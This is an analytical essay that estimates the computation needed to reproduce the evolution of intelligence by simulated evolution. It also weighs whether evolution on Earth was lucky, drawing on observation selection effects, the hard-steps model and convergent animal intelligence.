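Alexander cites an estimate that the computation available for the largest training runs is growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. If that continued, a single run would reach 2 × 10^33 FLOP in about 13 years. But part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, and spending can't keep multiplying for that long.

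Buying more computers also doesn't remove the need to wait for each generation. At a thousand times normal speed, 7 million years of evolution would take 7,000 years. Finishing in one year would require running each simulated brain 7 million times faster than a real one, at 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That would mean dividing each brain among millions of processors that could exchange signals fast enough to keep up.

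### An hour instead of a lifetime

The most attractive way to reduce the computation is to score each copy quickly. Replacing a 20-year life (about 175,000 hours) with a one-hour test cuts the total by a factor of about 10^5, to roughly 10^28 FLOP, or only about a hundred times a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

But an hour is enough only if the copy already knows what it needs for the test. If it has to learn first, the learning takes most of the computation.

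| What each copy does | Total for the search (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Lives for 20 years | 2 × 10^33 |
| Grows up for ten years, then takes a one-hour test | 10^33 |
| Learns intensively for one year, then takes a one-hour test | 10^32 |
| Takes a one-hour test immediately | 10^28 |

Whether a copy can be tested without going through a childhood depends on what the engineer varies. If mutations change the connections of an adult brain, a short test may be enough, because each copy inherits everything its parent had learned. If they change how the brain learns, the benefit shows only after the copy has had time to learn something. If they change the instructions for growing a brain, each copy has to start as an infant. Natural selection succeeded by working on those instructions, so the search that allows the shortest tests is also the one least like natural selection.

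An hour also leaves time for only a few problems, so scores would be noisy. That matters less, because natural selection also worked despite noise, such as clever animals dying young by accident.

### Stronger selection and early rejection

An engineer could also try to use fewer generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage needed about 875 generations to spread. If a score based only on problem solving raised the advantage to 30%, the same formula would give about 90 generations.

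Fewer good mutations would also be lost with the stronger score. With a 3% advantage, a mutation has to appear about 17 times, on average, before it spreads. With a 30% advantage, its chance of spreading is roughly 40%, so two or three appearances are enough on average. Both effects suggest a saving of about a factor of ten, if a score could really make the advantage ten times larger. The saving would be smaller if helpful mutations are very rare, because the search would spend most of its time waiting for them to appear, and running fewer generations would also mean trying fewer mutations.

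Another option is to reject bad copies early, as AlphaEvolve does with faulty programs. Suppose nine in ten copies are obviously damaged within a day. Stopping them then cuts the computation by almost a factor of ten if the survivors live for 20 years. If the full test lasts only an hour, early rejection saves much less, so multiplying this factor of ten by the factor of 10^5 for the short test would count much of the same saving twice.

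### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, and leaving the others as they were in the ape-to-human calculation, gives the following totals.

| Assumption | Range | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to simulate a brain | 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^30 to 2 × 10^40 |
| Simulated time per copy | one hour to 20 years | 10^28 to 2 × 10^33 |
| Population | 10^4 to 10^7 | 2 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^36 |
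| Length of the search | 3 to 7 million years | 10^33 to 2 × 10^33 |

The computation per brain affects the answer most, changing it by almost ten orders of magnitude. Its range comes from published estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt cite. These estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail affects thought. The upper limit for the population comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who say fewer than 10^7 humans were alive at any time before agriculture. The three million years is the period when most of the growth in brain size took place.

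If a brain needs only 10^12 FLOP/s and a one-hour test is enough, the whole search takes about 10^25 FLOP, less than many companies already use to train one model. If every copy of the same brain needs a ten-year childhood instead, the search takes about 10^30 FLOP, or ten thousand training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An engineer can't choose how much computation a faithful brain simulation needs, but might be able to shorten the childhood. All these totals also assume that a second run would succeed in about as many trials as the first, which may have been lucky.

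## Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

In a 1976 passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, Hans Moravec argued that evolution had produced several kinds of intelligence without foresight, so engineers could have "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more formally in *The Singularity* (2010). Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

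The argument that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did could mean that the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by some method. It could also mean that they could solve it by running an evolutionary algorithm on a fast enough computer. Both readings assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce, but the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't establish that.

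Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. If there are enough planets, it will still evolve somewhere, and the inhabitants will look back on a history in which evolution succeeded. So will the inhabitants of a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In the first case, an engineer trying to evolve intelligence might have to repeat Earth's history 10^1000 times.

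### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10, and you have to judge how the coin landed.

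Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone has a number from 1 to 10, but after tails only 10 people in 1,000 do. Your number is therefore 100 times more likely after heads, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and leave heads and tails equally likely.

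| Rule | Odds before seeing the number | Odds after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| With self-indication | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. A universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life has about 10^1000 times as many observers as one where it almost never does. The assumption therefore multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 10^1000, which almost no other evidence could outweigh.

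It doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise as late as ours, 4.5 billion years after their planet formed. It best fits a process that typically takes several billion years and succeeds fairly often. Earth's history would then be a reasonable guide for an engineer.

Under this assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. That conclusion is too strong, which is a good reason not to base an engineering plan on the assumption.

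### Evidence from before the event

Other writers have tried to use our existence as evidence in a different way. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, not how probable it is now that we know it happened. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If they were equally likely to have used contraception or not, a child of theirs can be 99% sure that they didn't. By similar reasoning, Whitmire puts the probability that life starts easily on Earth-like planets above 91%.

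The weakness in this argument is that nobody picked Earth in advance and then waited to see whether life would appear. Even if life is rare, given enough planets somebody will still exist to do this calculation. Treating our existence as a surprise that needs explaining has much the same effect as the self-indication assumption, so people who reject one have reason to reject the other.

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) extend Whitmire's approach to civilisations. If a theory predicts an average of n active civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They reject any theory that gives humanity less than a 5% chance of existing, so n must be at least 0.051.

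Even if that is right, it gives engineers little reason for optimism. The observable universe has about 2 × 10^22 stars, so the limit allows civilisations to be as rare as one per 4 × 10^23 stars. If most of that rarity came from the difficulty of evolving intelligence, repeating Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it. The limit also ignores everything beyond the observable universe, and in a large enough universe, even an event with one chance in 10^1000 would happen somewhere.

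### Clever animals on separate branches

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans can't show whether evolution on Earth was lucky, but other species can provide evidence. Bats find their way by echolocation, and intelligent observers could exist on a planet without it. If echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here multiplies the odds of 100% over 1% by 100. The same reasoning applies to any ability that evolved outside the human line.

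Several animals became clever independently of our ancestors. The dates and abilities below are from Shulman and Bostrom.

| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | at least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crow | about 300 million years ago | Makes tools, deceives thieves to protect stored food |
| Elephant | about 100 million years ago | Uses tools, has some sense of number, recognises itself in a mirror |

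Complex learning and tool use appeared on several branches of the evolutionary tree, which would be surprising if they required an extraordinary accident after the first nervous systems. The octopus is the most striking case, because our last common ancestor with it was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

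This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited something from the same ancestor, and that inheritance may have been the lucky part. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times, but all of them use opsins, proteins that were already present in the common ancestor. Some equally obscure feature of early neurons may have made later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom also count the nervous system among the features that evolved only once.

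Similar behaviour may also come from different kinds of brain. A chess program can beat any person at chess, but its methods don't extend easily to other problems. An octopus's brain might likewise be unable to develop higher intelligence, however much evolution added to it.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. That would be strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve if every species had an equal chance of reaching it, but the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Humans already fill the role of dominant tool-user, have caused mass extinctions, and may have driven out the Neanderthals. Most civilisations could therefore be alone on their planet even if intelligence like theirs evolves fairly easily from a clever animal.

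However, humans can't have held back other species before humans existed, and clever animals may have had hundreds of millions of years to produce a civilisation. If that step were very easy, it would probably have happened earlier.

### Locks picked within the hour

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter based an argument on that late arrival. Evolution took most of the time available on Earth to produce us. The time evolution needs depends on biology, while the time available depends mainly on the Sun, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If evolution normally needed far less time than is available, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. If it normally needs far more, it will produce intelligence on only a few planets, and will tend to do so late, as it did here. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

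In this model, evolution has to pass a few "hard steps", which Carter defines in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares them to five locks that people have to pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five. In one successful attempt, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Nobody could tell from these times which lock takes 100 hours on average, and a lock that takes a million years on average would look the same.

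The times do give a clue to the number of hard locks. If there are n of them, the chance of opening them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among the successes, the openings fall roughly at random within the hour, so the gaps between them, including the one left at the end, are equal on average. This gives a simple estimate:

| number of hard steps ≈ time taken ÷ time left |

Earth has had liquid water for about 4.4 billion years. Older climate models predicted that carbon dioxide would fall too low for land plants in about another billion years, which implies four or five hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, found that plants might last up to another 1.86 billion years before heat kills them, which lowers the estimate to about 2.4 steps. The estimate doesn't measure how hard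 each step was, and Graham and colleagues note that even a single step could make intelligence extremely rare.

The model is better at ruling out a long series of lucky accidents. Earth has about a billion habitable years left, so we have used about 80% of the available time. If intelligence takes seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that complete them would do so this early. With 100 hard steps, the share would be 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. So luck can't have greatly sped up every stage of the evolution of intelligence.

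Luck could still have mattered in a single, quick step. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but the first kind to appear takes over the planet, and only one kind in a million can develop into a human brain. Most planets would then never evolve such a brain, but the timing on the others would look ordinary.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) present the most detailed challenge to the model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, which fits the model fairly well.

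But an event can be unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a structure for photosynthesis independently of plants about 100 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably never have known about them. The first lineage to take a step can also keep others out, or destroy the conditions that made the step possible. For example, life may have begun only once because it later added oxygen to the air, which would have prevented a second start.

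Mills and colleagues offer another reason for our late arrival. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this view, intelligence could not have evolved until the planet became suitable. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

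In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps may have been delayed until the environment was suitable. But without hard steps, he finds it difficult to explain why the gaps between the steps are all roughly similar to each other and to the time Earth has left. He also thinks that if civilisations arose easily, some would have spread far enough for us to see them. Mills and colleagues had already partly answered this last point, noting that most people who search for alien signals find the silence unsurprising because they have searched so little.

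The coincidence in timing is modest evidence. The gaps range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, and one new climate model nearly doubled the time left. A delay caused by oxygen also wouldn't rule out a hard step afterwards. If the window opened 400 million years ago and has a billion years left, humans appeared 29% of the way through it. With one hard step, 29% of successful planets would finish that early, and with two, about 8% would.

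The origin of life may not have been a hard step. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions, after allowing for the selection effect. The result depends on a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, and it does not show how easily life becomes intelligent.

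### The step without a second example

An engineer who starts with an animal-like model avoids much of this dispute. A faithful copy of a chimpanzee's brain already contains the results of every evolutionary step up to the chimpanzee, however lucky those steps were, including any hidden advantage in its neurons. The remaining question is how much luck the human line needed after it split from that of the copied animal.

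The hard-steps model gives a rough answer. Suppose there were five hard steps in 4.4 billion years, and the last was human intelligence. Each of the other four was equally likely to have happened at any point in that time. The table shows the chance that at least one of them came after the split.

| Animal copied | Time since the split | Chance of another hard step since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6 million years | 0.5% |
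| Elephant | 100 million years | 9% |
| Crow | 300 million years | 25% |
| Octopus | 560 million years | 42% |

The figures for crows and octopuses are probably too high, because the repeated evolution of clever animals suggests that much of this stretch of evolution was not hard. For a chimpanzee, the model allows at most one hard step, as Shulman and Bostrom also conclude. But that step is human intelligence, which has no second example, and the model can't be used to tell whether it was easy, hard or almost impossible.

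The rapid growth of our ancestors' brains doesn't settle this either. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, describes a hypothetical brain with two connected parts, one that selection can improve easily and one that appears only by extraordinary luck. Until the second part appears, a crude substitute does its job. Ordinary selection then makes fast progress because it has something much better to build on. The fossils would show quick growth even though the event that allowed it almost never happens.

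Some evidence counts against such a sudden arrival. Mills and colleagues cite a comparison of species that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. This makes a gradual path from ape to human more plausible, though a small difference in how the abilities work together could still have been the improbable part.

An engineer could eventually test whether the step to human-level intelligence was lucky by running the search many times from the same chimpanzee-like model. If one run in three reached human level, the step was not very lucky, at least under the engineer's conditions. If a thousand runs all failed, the step might have been lucky, or the tests might have been badly designed. Either way, the test would avoid the selection effect, because the engineer would see the failed runs as well as the successful ones.
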